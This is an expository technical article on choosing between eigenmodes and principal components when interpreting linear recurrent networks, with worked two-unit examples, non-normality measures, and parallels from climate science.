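# Eigenmodes and principal components as units for interpreting linear networks

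## Linear networks, their eigenmodes and their principal components

In a linear network, the units' activity at the next time step is a fixed matrix times their current activity, plus any external input. There are two standard ways to decompose this activity. *Eigenmodes* are patterns that the network only scales from one step to the next. *Principal components* are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the activity's variance they account for. The two sets of directions are the same in some networks but differ in many others, where anyone explaining what the network does has to choose between them.

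Choosing between eigenmodes and principal components is part of a larger problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. Individual neurons work badly as parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. Principal components were an early candidate, but they have become less popular in work on language models, mostly because there can't be more of them than the activity has dimensions, and language models seem to represent more features than that. Eigenmodes have the same limit. The linear case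 is still worth understanding because one can check every claim about a decomposition with pencil and paper.

### The linear recurrence

Write the activities of $n$ units at time $t$ as a vector $x(t)$. The network follows

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$ one step later, $u(t)$ is the input, and $B$ distributes the input over the units. Neuroscientists use the same equation for brain recordings; *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* introduces it as the simplest model of how a population of neurons evolves. The continuous-time version is $dx/dt = Mx + Bu$. Without input, the state after a time $\Delta t$ is $e^{M\Delta t}$ times the current state, so sampling a continuous system at regular intervals gives a discrete one with $A = e^{M\Delta t}$. The eigenvectors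 stay the same, and an eigenvalue $\gamma$ of $M$ becomes $\lambda = e^{\gamma \Delta t}$. The choice of version makes no important difference, and the discrete one is easier to compute by hand.

The equation is tractable because the effects of inputs add up. An input $u$ contributes $A^kBu$ to the state $k$ steps after first entering it, whatever other inputs arrive in the meantime.

Trained networks are almost never linear, so researchers study them using linear approximations near a *fixed point*, a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. Close enough to such a point, a Taylor expansion replaces the nonlinear update with its matrix of first derivatives, the Jacobian, which takes the place of $A$. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, did this for recurrent networks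 that process a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They searched numerically for states that barely move when no input arrives, found roughly 500 for each architecture, and computed the Jacobian at each. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point was good over a single step, missing the true next state by around 10%. Over many steps, however, the errors accumulated, the trajectories diverged, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original.

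### Eigenmodes

A right eigenvector of $A$ is a nonzero vector $r$ with $Ar = \lambda r$ for some scalar $\lambda$. If the network starts in the pattern $r$ and receives no further input, its state after $k$ steps is $\lambda^k r$, which is the same pattern scaled by $\lambda^k$.

Most states aren't eigenvectors, but if $A$ has $n$ independent eigenvectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ (it can fail to only when some eigenvalues coincide exactly), every state is a unique mixture $x = c_1r_1 + \dots + c_nr_n$. To find the amount $c_a$ of each mode one needs the *left* eigenvectors, the vectors with $\ell_a^\top A = \lambda_a \ell_a^\top$. Sandwich $A$ between a left eigenvector and a right eigenvector of two different modes and evaluate the product both ways:

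$$\ell_a^\top A\, r_b = \lambda_a\, \ell_a^\top r_b = \lambda_b\, \ell_a^\top r_b.$$

If the eigenvalues differ, $\ell_a^\top r_b$ has to be zero. Each left eigenvector is therefore blind to every mode but its own, and once its length is set so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$, the amount of mode $a$ in the state is just $c_a = \ell_a^\top x$. Multiplying the whole recurrence by $\ell_a^\top$ gives

$$c_a(t+1) = \lambda_a\, c_a(t) + \ell_a^\top B\,u(t).$$

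This is the main attraction of eigenmodes. The $n$ tangled equations have become $n$ separate ones, and none of them mentions any other mode.

In matrix form, $A = R\Lambda L$, with the right eigenvectors as columns of $R$, the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, and the left eigenvectors as rows of $L = R^{-1}$. The right eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) states explicitly for its trained networks. When they are orthogonal, each left eigenvector points in the same direction as its right eigenvector, and the distinction doesn't matter. When they are not, the pattern in which a mode appears, $r_a$, has a different direction from $\ell_a$, which determines which inputs excite the mode. Terminology varies, and *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust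 Encoding of Familiar Stimuli* (2024), for instance, uses "dynamical mode" for the left eigenvector. Below, "eigenmode" means the right eigenvector, and the left eigenvector is its readout.

The eigenvalue gives the mode's timing. A mode with $|\lambda| < 1$ decays and one with $|\lambda| > 1$ grows. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ for a decaying mode gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|},$$

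the number of steps in which the mode shrinks to about 37% of its size. For $\lambda = 0.5$ that is 1.4 steps, for 0.9 it is 9.5, and for 0.99 about 100. (In continuous time, $\tau = -1/\mathrm{Re}\,\gamma$.) In the sentiment networks one step is one token, roughly a word, so the formula turns eigenvalues into a memory span. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that in a network trained on Yelp reviews the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, which means an eigenvalue of about 0.999. The next two lasted around 100 tokens and the rest less. The average review ran to about 175 words, so only a handful of modes could carry anything from its beginning to its end.

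A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs $\rho e^{\pm i\theta}$. Each pair corresponds to a plane rather than a line. In suitable coordinates, each step rotates activity in that plane by an angle $\theta$ and multiplies its size by $\rho$. If a step lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the frequency is $\theta/(2\pi\Delta t)$. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives an example from a trained network that can switch between two rhythms. At one of the network's fixed points, exactly one oscillating pair was unstable, with a frequency of 27.7 Hz and a modulus of 1.008. An oscillation that grows by 0.8% per step takes about 125 steps to grow by a factor of $e$, and the nonlinearity must eventually stop this growth. When the network ran freely, it settled into a rhythm in the same frequency band, so the linear analysis had roughly predicted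 the nonlinear behaviour.

### Principal components and singular vectors

One computes eigenmodes from $A$ alone and principal components (PCs) from recorded activity alone. To find the PCs, one records the state at many moments, subtracts the mean, and averages the products of every pair of units. This gives the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. The variance of the activity along a unit-length direction $w$ is $w^\top \Sigma w$. The first PC is the direction with the largest variance, and each later PC is the direction with the largest variance among those orthogonal to all earlier PCs. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe PCs as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance.

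The principal components (PCs) of the activity are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the variance along each PC is the corresponding eigenvalue. Eigenmodes are also eigenvectors, but of the dynamics, which causes some confusion. The method always makes PCs orthogonal, whatever network produced the activity, because a covariance matrix is symmetric.

The *variance explained* by a PC is its variance as a share of the total. In the sentiment networks, the top two or three PCs explained about 90% of the variance over 1,000 test reviews, while the activity of untrained networks spread over far more dimensions. A researcher can therefore plot nearly all of a trained network's movement in two or three dimensions, which is a large part of why people like PCA. But PCA ignores time, so shuffling the recorded states leaves the covariance matrix, and therefore every PC, unchanged.

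A third decomposition often gets mixed up with both of these. The singular value decomposition writes $A = USV^\top$, where the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so are the columns $u_i$ of $U$, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative gains $s_i$. In other words $Av_i = s_iu_i$: the pattern $v_i$ goes in and the pattern $u_i$ comes out, $s_i$ times as long. The first pair gives the largest amplification that the network can achieve in one step. Unlike an eigenmode, a singular vector generally comes out pointing somewhere else, so two steps of the network do not simply multiply it by $s_i^2$. And unlike PCs, the singular vectors of $A$ involve no data. (The usual way to compute PCs is an SVD too, but of the table of recorded activity, not of $A$.)

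The three decompositions nearly coincide when the matrix is *normal*, meaning $AA^\top = A^\top A$. Normal matrices are exactly those with a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, and their singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices and rotations are both normal. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) states that the spectral decomposition of a normal matrix fully determines its behaviour. If the matrix is non-normal, activity can grow temporarily even though every mode decays, which the eigenvalues alone don't show.

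### A symmetric network with numbers

Take two units, each of which keeps 0.7 of its own activity and receives 0.2 of the other's:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network maps $(1,1)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$. Its eigenmodes are therefore the sum of the two units, with eigenvalue 0.9 and a decay time of 9.5 steps, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.5 and a decay time of 1.4 steps. The two modes are orthogonal, so the left and right eigenvectors coincide. If only unit 1 is active at the start, the state $(1,0)$ is an equal mixture of both modes. Five steps later the state is $(0.311, 0.280)$, so the difference between the units has nearly vanished, while more than half of the sum remains.

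Now add noise: at every step each unit receives its own independent random kick with variance 1. Let $c$ be the amount of one mode, measured along its unit-length eigenvector. Because that eigenvector has length 1 and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the kick to the mode also has variance 1, and

$$c(t+1) = \lambda\, c(t) + \text{kick}.$$

Once the activity has settled down, its variance $v$ must be the same before and after a step, so $v = \lambda^2 v + 1$, which gives

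$$v = \frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

For the sum this is $1/0.19 = 5.26$, and for the difference $1/0.75 = 1.33$. The same reasoning gives the covariance $q$ between the two modes. Their kicks are uncorrelated because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, so $q = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times q$, which means $q = 0$. Since the modes are orthogonal and have zero covariance, they are also the principal components, and the recordings alone would give the same two axes as the matrix. The first PC is the sum, with 80% of the variance, and the second is the difference, with the other 20%.

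The same argument holds for any normal matrix whose modes all decay, provided the noise is equal and independent. For a complex pair, the variance is $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$ in every direction of the plane, so PCA can at most find the plane and picks axes within it arbitrarily. Eigenvalues of equal size cause the same sort of ambiguity.

Even here, PCA cannot distinguish a mode with eigenvalue $-0.9$, which flips sign at every step, from one with eigenvalue $+0.9$, which drifts slowly, because the variance depends on $\lambda^2$ and is the same for both. The condition on the noise also matters. If the noise enters only unit 1, the first PC tilts by about 21 degrees away from the sum and towards unit 1, although $A$ and both its eigenmodes are unchanged.

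### What an interpreter wants from a unit

In this last part, "unit" means a unit of explanation, one of the pieces someone divides the network into to understand it, and not a neuron.

A unit for interpreting a linear network should evolve independently of the other units. If its next value depends on all the others, explaining it soon requires explaining the whole network. Eigenmodes evolve independently by construction.

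A few units should also cover most of the activity, so that a person can keep them in mind. PCs are the natural choice for this because no set of $k$ directions captures more variance than the top $k$ PCs.

Another test is intervention. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) build their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, around this idea. They treat the parts of a network as *mediators*, intermediate quantities through which an input affects an output. A common measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect, the difference in output between a normal run and a run with the mediator forced to another value. In a linear network, pushing the state by an amount $\delta$ along a direction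 $d$ changes a readout $w^\top x$ taken $k$ steps later by $\delta\, w^\top A^k d$. A direction can carry a lot of variance and still have little effect on the readout, so a compact summary can fail this test.

Finally, a part should depend on the network and not on the method that found it. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) challenges interpretability in general on this point. Its main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Retraining it with another random seed or dictionary size produces materially different features from the same activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, that ideal units be unique, complete and atomic, and finds that sparse autoencoders fall short of it.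 For example, a feature for "Einstein" in one dictionary decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some of these requirements are easy to meet in a linear network. Any $n$ independent directions are complete, and an eigenmode is atomic in a fairly clear sense, because no smaller piece of the activity evolves on its own.

In the symmetric network, one pair of axes meets all four demands. The sum evolves by itself, carries 80% of the variance under equal noise, and is the same whether computed from the weights or the recordings. A push of size $\delta$ along it leaves $0.9^k\delta$ after $k$ steps and doesn't affect the difference. But this is a very easy case, because the eigenvectors are orthogonal. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) examined a collection of real networks from many disciplines and found strong non-normality throughout. When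 the eigenvectors aren't orthogonal, a single basis may not meet all four demands.

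## How non-normal dynamics pull the two bases apart

The symmetric network had eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Here is another network with exactly the same eigenvalues:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength 2 but receives no input from it. As before, each unit receives independent noise of variance 1 at every step. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so the two modes still decay over 9.5 and 1.4 steps, and the eigenvalues alone don't distinguish this network from the symmetric one. But the total variance of its activity is 80.6, compared with 6.6 in the symmetric network, and one of its principal components points far from either eigenmode.

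### Where the covariance comes from

Computing the PCs from the matrix, without any recordings, takes one equation. Suppose the kicks have covariance $Q$ and are independent from one step to the next. The next state is $Ax(t)$ plus a kick that has nothing to do with $x(t)$. Multiply the next state by its own transpose and average, and the cross-terms between state and kick vanish:

$$\Sigma(t+1) = A\,\Sigma(t)\,A^\top + Q.$$

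If every mode decays, the covariance converges to the same value from any starting point. This *stationary covariance* satisfies

$$\Sigma = A\Sigma A^\top + Q,$$

which is the discrete *Lyapunov equation*. (The continuous-time version, for $dx/dt = Mx$ plus white noise, is $M\Sigma + \Sigma M^\top = -Q$.) Substituting the right-hand side into itself repeatedly gives the solution as a sum over the ages of the kicks:

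$$\Sigma = Q + AQA^\top + A^2Q(A^2)^\top + \dots$$

The $k$-th power term is the variance that kicks from $k$ steps ago still contribute today.

It helps to write the same thing in terms of modes. The amount of mode $a$ in the state is $c_a = \ell_a^\top x$, so the kicks to modes $a$ and $b$ have covariance $\ell_a^\top Q\,\ell_b$. The steady-state argument that gave $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ for a single mode now gives

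$$C_{ab} = \frac{\ell_a^\top Q\,\ell_b}{1-\lambda_a\lambda_b}$$

for the covariance of any two mode amounts. (With complex eigenvalues, $\ell_b$ and $\lambda_b$ become their complex conjugates.) Each mode evolves without reference to the others, but two modes that receive correlated kicks have correlated amounts. Independence of the equations doesn't imply independence of the activity.

### When principal components can be eigenmodes

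If the PCs are all eigenvectors of $A$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ are distinct, then $A$ is normal. Let the columns of a matrix $P$ be the unit-length PCs. These are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $\Sigma$, so they are orthogonal and $P^\top P = I$. By assumption $A$ only scales each column of $P$, so $AP = P\Lambda$ for some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, and therefore $A = P\Lambda P^\top$. Then $AA^\top$ and $A^\top A$ both equal $P\Lambda^2P^\top$, so $A$ is normal by definition.

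Distinct eigenvalues aren't needed for the conclusion that $A$ is normal. They make each eigenmode unique up to its length, so that one can talk about *the* eigenmodes and say that they are the PCs. (A complex pair needs slightly more care, because no real direction is an eigenvector of a rotation. The statement still holds if one allows complex combinations of PCs that have equal variance.)

The proof requires only that PCs are orthogonal and doesn't use the Lyapunov equation, so the same argument applies to any method that returns orthogonal directions. Neither recording for longer nor changing the noise will remove the mismatch.

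In a non-normal network, therefore, at least one PC is not an eigenmode, though the others might be. If unit 2 in the example had no memory, with 0 in place of 0.5, the first PC would be exactly the slow eigenmode (unit 1 on its own), but the second PC would lie 66 degrees from the nearest eigenmode.

Even in a normal network, whether the eigenmodes match the PCs depends on the noise. The left eigenvectors of a normal network are the same as the right ones and are orthonormal, so the matrix $C$ above is the activity covariance written in the axes of the eigenmodes. The modes are PCs exactly when $C$ is diagonal, which requires $\ell_a^\top Q\,\ell_b = 0$ for every pair of different modes. This means the noise covariance $Q$ must have the same eigenvectors as $A$. Noise of equal strength in every direction, with $Q$ a multiple of the identity, meets this condition for every normal matrix,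 but most other noise does not.

It fails in the symmetric network with noise only in unit 1. Every kick pushes the sum and the difference of the two units by the same amount, so the two modes receive perfectly correlated kicks, each with variance 0.5. The formula gives variances of 2.63 and 0.67 for the modes and a covariance of $0.5/0.55 = 0.91$ between them. This covariance tilts the first PC by 21 degrees. The noise is uncorrelated between units, since only one unit receives any, but its unevenness is enough to correlate the kicks to the modes.

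### The result in climate science

Meteorologists knew that principal components (PCs) can differ from a system's dynamical modes long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. They call PCs *empirical orthogonal functions* (EOFs) and have used them since Edward Lorenz introduced them to the field in 1956. An EOF of a temperature field is a map, and Gerald North showed in 1984 that often no single physical process produces even the map with the most variance. He studied a continuous field governed by a linear differential equation with random forcing, and found that EOFs correspond to the dynamical modes only in a very special class of such systems.

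Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), with North as a co-author, restate his argument for finite-dimensional vectors in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*. The two bases match only if the dynamics are normal and the noise is either white in space or happens to share the eigenvectors of the dynamics, a coincidence they consider highly unlikely. They add that the linearised dynamics of the atmosphere and ocean are generically non-normal, especially where there is shear or where a fast system is coupled to a slow one, so one should expect a mismatch by default. Dhor and Chen prove the discrete-time version and apply it to linear models fitted to transformers.

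The review contains a similar two-dimensional example, in which a fast variable drives a slow one and decays ten times as quickly. The angle between the two eigenvectors is adjustable. When it is 70 degrees, which is fairly close to orthogonal, the review's equations give a first PC 46 degrees from the nearest eigenvector and a second PC 26 degrees from the nearest one. However, noise enters only the fast variable in that example, so uneven noise and non-normality both contribute to the mismatch. The two-unit network above has equal noise in both units, so any mismatch there comes from non-normality alone.

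Their most practical case is El Niño. The leading EOF of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific looks much like a mature El Niño and accounts for a large share of the variance. But the perturbations that grow into a mature event look very little like it. In a normal system the two patterns would be the same, because forcing in the shape of the least-damped mode produces the strongest response, in that same shape. Someone who mistook the EOF for a dynamical mode would therefore watch for the wrong warning signs. In his lecture slides, *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes for Ocean, Atmosphere, and Climate*, Monahan makes the general point by distinguishing between describing variance efficiently and explaining how the dynamics produce it.

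### The two-unit example: eigenvectors and transient

Activity in unit 1 alone stays in unit 1, so the eigenmode with eigenvalue 0.9 is $r_1 = (1, 0)$. The other eigenmode is proportional to $(5, -1)$, because $A$ maps this vector to $(4.5 - 2,\, -0.5) = (2.5, -0.5)$, which is half of it. Scaled to unit length, it is $r_2 = (0.981, -0.196)$. The angle between the two modes has tangent 1/5, so it is 11.3 degrees. Both modes consist mostly of activity in unit 1.

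The left eigenvectors, $\ell_1 = (1, 5)$ and $\ell_2 = (0, -5.10)$, are quite different, and both are far longer than the modes they read out. The amount of the slow mode in a state depends five times as strongly on unit 2 as on unit 1, even though unit 2 has zero activity in the slow mode. Unit 2 is therefore the best place to excite the slow mode, but a person who inspected only the right eigenvectors would conclude that it has nothing to do with that mode.

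Now start the network with unit 2 active and unit 1 silent, without noise. The left eigenvectors give the mode amounts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 5\,r_1 - 5.10\,r_2.$$

A state of length 1 consists of two modes each about five times as long, which cancel almost exactly. In unit 1 their contributions are $+5$ and $-5$. As the modes decay at different rates the cancellation fails, and the activity of unit 1 after $k$ steps is

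$$x_1(k) = 5\,(0.9^k - 0.5^k).$$

Unit 1's activity is 2 after one step, 2.8 after two, and 3.02 after three. At step 3 the slow mode contributes 3.65 of its original 5, while the fast one has shrunk from $-5$ to $-0.63$. After that, the slow mode's decay dominates, and unit 1 doesn't drop below 1 until step 16. So the activity triples although both modes shrink at every step. This is called transient growth, and some neural circuits appear to use it.

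*Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (Poggialini, Di Santo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same geometry in a model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The linearised model has a triangular matrix like this one when it is written in terms of the sum and difference of the two populations' activity. When excitation and inhibition nearly balance, the matrix's eigenvectors become almost parallel, and representing any perturbation that points away from them takes large contributions from both.

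The large coefficients are themselves a problem for interpretation. The state contains 5 units of the slow mode, even though that mode lies along unit 1, which is silent. This coefficient correctly predicts what the network will do once the fast mode has decayed, but it is nearly useless for describing what the network is doing now.

### The two-unit example: principal components

With the noise switched on again, the Lyapunov equation for this network is three ordinary equations, which one can solve from the bottom up, as Dhor and Chen do for the general triangular case:

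$$\Sigma_{22} = 0.25\,\Sigma_{22} + 1,$$
$$\Sigma_{12} = 0.45\,\Sigma_{12} + \Sigma_{22},$$
$$\Sigma_{11} = 0.81\,\Sigma_{11} + 3.6\,\Sigma_{12} + 4\,\Sigma_{22} + 1.$$

The solutions are $\Sigma_{22} = 1.33$, $\Sigma_{12} = 2.42$ and $\Sigma_{11} = 79.3$. We can check $\Sigma_{11}$ by summing over the ages of kicks. Kicks to unit 1 contribute $1/0.19 = 5.26$ to that unit's variance, and kicks to unit 2 contribute $\sum_k x_1(k)^2 = 74.0$, for a total of 79.3. So more than nine-tenths of the variance in unit 1 comes from noise in unit 2.

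The first PC lies 1.8 degrees from unit 1's axis, which is the direction of the slow eigenmode, so for most purposes the PC and the eigenmode match. The PC's variance is 79.3 (98.4% of the total), which agrees with $\Sigma_{11}$ to three figures because the PC is so close to unit 1's axis. The second PC is perpendicular to the first, so it lies almost exactly along unit 2's axis, 77 degrees from the nearest eigenmode.

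One could argue that this hardly matters. The mismatched PC carries 1.6% of the variance, and the one that carries everything else is nearly an eigenmode. A researcher who kept only the first PC would have a plot that misses almost nothing. But consider what happens when the researcher goes on to estimate the dynamics from it. Regressing the first PC on its own previous value gives a coefficient of

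$$p_1^\top A\,p_1 = 0.962,$$

where $p_1$ is the first PC. This corresponds to a time constant of 25.6 steps. The slowest mode in the network has a time constant of 9.5 steps, so the estimate is too long by a factor of 2.7, even with unlimited data. The reason is that the discarded PC drives the retained one with strength 1.99. When the first PC is high, unit 2 also tends to be high and is about to push it up further, and the regression credits that push to the first PC's own persistence. An error of less than 2 degrees in direction and 2% in variance has produced a very wrong timescale. Monahan and colleagues warn about this in passing, noting that an EOF with little variance is not necessarily dynamically irrelevant.

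### "Variance explained" by an eigenmode

The variances of the PCs add up to the total variance, so each PC can be said to "explain" a share of the activity. The same calculation works for eigenmodes in the symmetric network, but in the two-unit example the eigenmodes' variances don't add up to the total, so they can't be read as shares of the activity.

The variance of each mode's amount follows from the formula for $C_{ab}$. Both left eigenvectors have squared length 26, so each mode receives kicks of variance 26, although the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The variances are therefore

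$$C_{11} = \frac{26}{0.19} = 136.8, \qquad C_{22} = \frac{26}{0.75} = 34.7.$$

Each of these is a variance along a unit-length pattern, so it should be comparable with the total of 80.6. As shares of the total they are 170% and 43%. The accounts balance only with a cross-term, twice the covariance of the two amounts times the overlap of the two patterns:

$$2\,C_{12}\,(r_1^\top r_2) = 2 \times (-46.4) \times 0.981 = -90.9,$$

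or $-113\%$ of the total. The slow mode "explains" 170% of the variance because most of what it contributes is cancelled by the fast mode, just as in the transient.

Another method is to project the activity orthogonally onto each mode's direction and measure the variance there. No share can then exceed 100%. The slow mode's share is 98% and the fast mode's is 93%. These sum to 192% because both modes point along unit 1, so the same activity is counted twice. Neither method divides the variance between the modes, and no method could do so correctly, because the cross-term belongs to both modes jointly.

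In principle, the cross-term can vanish if the kicks to different modes are uncorrelated. The shares then add up to 100%, even though the PCs still differ from the modes. In a non-normal network, equal independent noise never produces uncorrelated kicks. The noise has to be uneven, or correlated between units, in just the right way. Real data don't seem to meet this condition. Penland and Ghil (1993), in *Forecasting Northern Hemisphere 700mb geopotential height anomalies using empirical normal modes*, fitted a randomly forced linear model to atmospheric pressure-surface heights and found that its modes were usually correlated with each other, even at the same moment. They concluded that forecasts should use combinations of modes.

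### Stronger and weaker coupling

If we replace the arbitrary 2 in the corner of the matrix with $c$, the angle between the modes has tangent $0.4/c$. For any $c$, a unit kick to unit 2 has its greatest effect on unit 1 after three steps, and that effect is $1.51c$. The *eigenvector condition number* $\kappa$ in the table is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of unit-length eigenvectors. For two modes an angle $\theta$ apart, it equals $\cot(\theta/2)$, so it is 1 when the modes are orthogonal and grows without limit as they become parallel.

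| Coupling $c$ | Angle between modes | $\kappa$ | Peak of unit 1 after a kick to unit 2 | Second PC to nearest mode | First PC's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 0 | 0° | 80% |
| 0.3 | 53° | 2.0 | 0.45 | 33° | 84% |
| 2 | 11.3° | 10.1 | 3.02 | 77° | 98.4% |
| 10 | 2.3° | 50 | 15.1 | 87° | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.23° | 500 | 151 | 89.7° | over 99.99% |

As the coupling grows, both modes and the first PC converge on unit 1's axis, while the second PC converges on unit 2's axis, where there is no mode. Dhor and Chen prove this limit for any two eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and show that the cosine of the remaining angle shrinks at least as fast as $1/\kappa$. The last row agrees with their numerical check, which they ran at about the condition number they measured in the worst-conditioned of their three language models. They present the family as an example, and it doesn't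 show that every non-normal matrix separates the bases this much.

In two dimensions, geometry alone limits how well the two bases can align. If the modes are $\theta$ apart, at least one of any two perpendicular axes must be $(90° - \theta)/2$ or more from the nearest mode. For the original coupling of 2, this minimum is 39 degrees. The second PC is actually 77 degrees from the nearest mode, because most of the variance lies along the modes, so the first PC falls close to them and the second must be perpendicular to it.

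As the coupling grows, the variance shares also approach a limit of 178% and 45%, with a cross-term of $-123\%$, and the network with coupling 2 is already close to it. At the weak coupling of 0.3, the shares are 100% and 25%, with a cross-term of $-25\%$. These are perhaps more dangerous, because a reader could mistake a slow mode that "explains 100% of the variance" for a real finding.

In the row for 0.3, the matrix's largest singular value is below 1, so no state grows at any step. Yet the second PC is already 33 degrees from the nearest mode. The mismatch between the bases therefore appears well before transient growth, the most striking effect of non-normality. The absence of growth does not show that PCs and eigenmodes are interchangeable.

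### Measuring non-normality

The condition number depends only on the eigenvectors. Another common measure, named after the numerical analyst Peter Henrici, compares the size of the matrix with the size of its eigenvalues:

$$d_H(A) = \sqrt{\|A\|_F^2 - \sum_a|\lambda_a|^2},$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The idea behind this *departure from normality* is that one can rotate the axes so that any matrix becomes triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal (the axes may have to be complex). Rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the formula measures whatever sits above the diagonal, which is zero exactly when the matrix is normal. The two-unit example is triangular to begin with. Its squared entries sum to 5.06, its squared eigenvalues to 1.06, and the departure is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, the coupling itself. Dividing by $\|A\|_F$ gives a version that lies between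 0 and 1, here 0.89.

The two measures agree about which matrices are normal and can disagree about almost everything else. Some variations on the example, all with the same triangular layout, show how:

| Eigenvalues | Coupling, which equals $d_H$ | $\kappa$ | Can activity grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 2 | 10.1 | Yes |
| 0.9 and −0.9 | 2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 and 0.899 | 0.1 | 200 | No |

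In the last row, the coupling is weak and the activity never grows, but the condition number is twenty times that of the original example because the eigenvalues are nearly equal. When two modes decay at almost the same rate, even a tiny coupling is enough to make their eigenvectors nearly parallel. If the eigenvalues are exactly equal, the two eigenvectors merge into one and $\kappa$ is infinite.

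So a large condition number means that the eigenmodes are fragile and that mode amounts will be large and cancelling, but the dynamics need not be dramatic. The condition number also gives an upper limit on activity: from any starting state, activity after $k$ steps is at most $\kappa\,|\lambda_{\max}|^k$ times its initial size. For the original example at step 3, the limit is 7.4 and the true maximum over all starting states is 3.1. Henrici's departure is closer to the strength of the interaction between modes, but it doesn't involve the spacing of the eigenvalues, so it indicates little about how nearly parallel the modes are.

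Poggialini and colleagues found a similar gap in their neural model. They used the angle between eigenvectors as a stand-in for non-normality and compared it with *reactivity*, the fastest rate at which any perturbation can initially grow. They could get many different reactivities at the same angle by strengthening all the connections together. Non-normality is necessary but not sufficient for growth in a stable system, and the same amount of non-normality can accompany different amounts of growth.

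Whether PCs and eigenmodes match depends on the eigenvectors, so the condition number $\kappa$ is the more relevant measure. Dhor and Chen report values between 38 and 495 for language models, but these call for some caution. The smallest gaps they report between eigenvalues are around 0.001, and gaps that narrow can produce a large $\kappa$ with very little coupling. Their conclusion that the two bases differ still stands, but inferring strong transient growth would require other evidence.

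### Large random networks

The two-unit example doesn't show whether a typical large network behaves the same way. The standard test case is a network of $N$ units whose connection strengths are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics*, worked out how the variance of such a network is distributed over its PCs when $N$ is large and every unit receives independent noise of equal variance.

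Let each connection have variance $g/N$. The eigenvalues then fill a disc in the complex plane evenly, with radius $\sqrt g$, so the network is stable if $g < 1$. (Many papers in neuroscience write $g$ for the standard deviation instead, and their formulas have $g^2$ wherever $g$ appears here.)

To summarise the PC variances $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ in one number, researchers use the *participation ratio*, which Tiberi, Dahmen and Helias (2023), in *Hidden Connectivity Structures Control Collective Network Dynamics*, define as

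$$D = \frac{\bigl(\sum_a \mu_a\bigr)^2}{\sum_a \mu_a^2}.$$

$D$ measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one PC and $N$ if the variance is spread equally over all $N$ PCs. It is 1.48 for the symmetric two-unit network and 1.03 for the non-normal one.

For the large random network, Zavatone-Veth finds that the average PC variance is $1/(1-g)$ and the average squared variance is $1/\bigl((1-g)^3(1+g)\bigr)$. Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the participation ratio per unit:

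$$\frac{D}{N} = 1 - g^2.$$

How much of this is due to non-normality? To find out, compare it with a normal matrix that has the same eigenvalues. There each PC variance is $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$. Because the eigenvalues fill the disc evenly, $s = |\lambda|^2$ is evenly distributed between 0 and $g$, and the two averages are simple integrals:

$$\frac1g\int_0^g\frac{ds}{1-s} = -\frac{\ln(1-g)}{g}, \qquad \frac1g\int_0^g\frac{ds}{(1-s)^2} = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

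The participation ratio per unit for the normal matrix is therefore

$$\frac{D}{N} = (1-g)\left(\frac{\ln(1-g)}{g}\right)^2.$$

At $g = 0.9$, the random network has a ratio of 0.19 and its normal counterpart has a ratio of 0.65, although their eigenvalues are identical. In a network of 1,000 units, these ratios correspond to about 190 and 650 effective dimensions. The average variance per unit is also higher in the random network, at 10 compared with 2.6.

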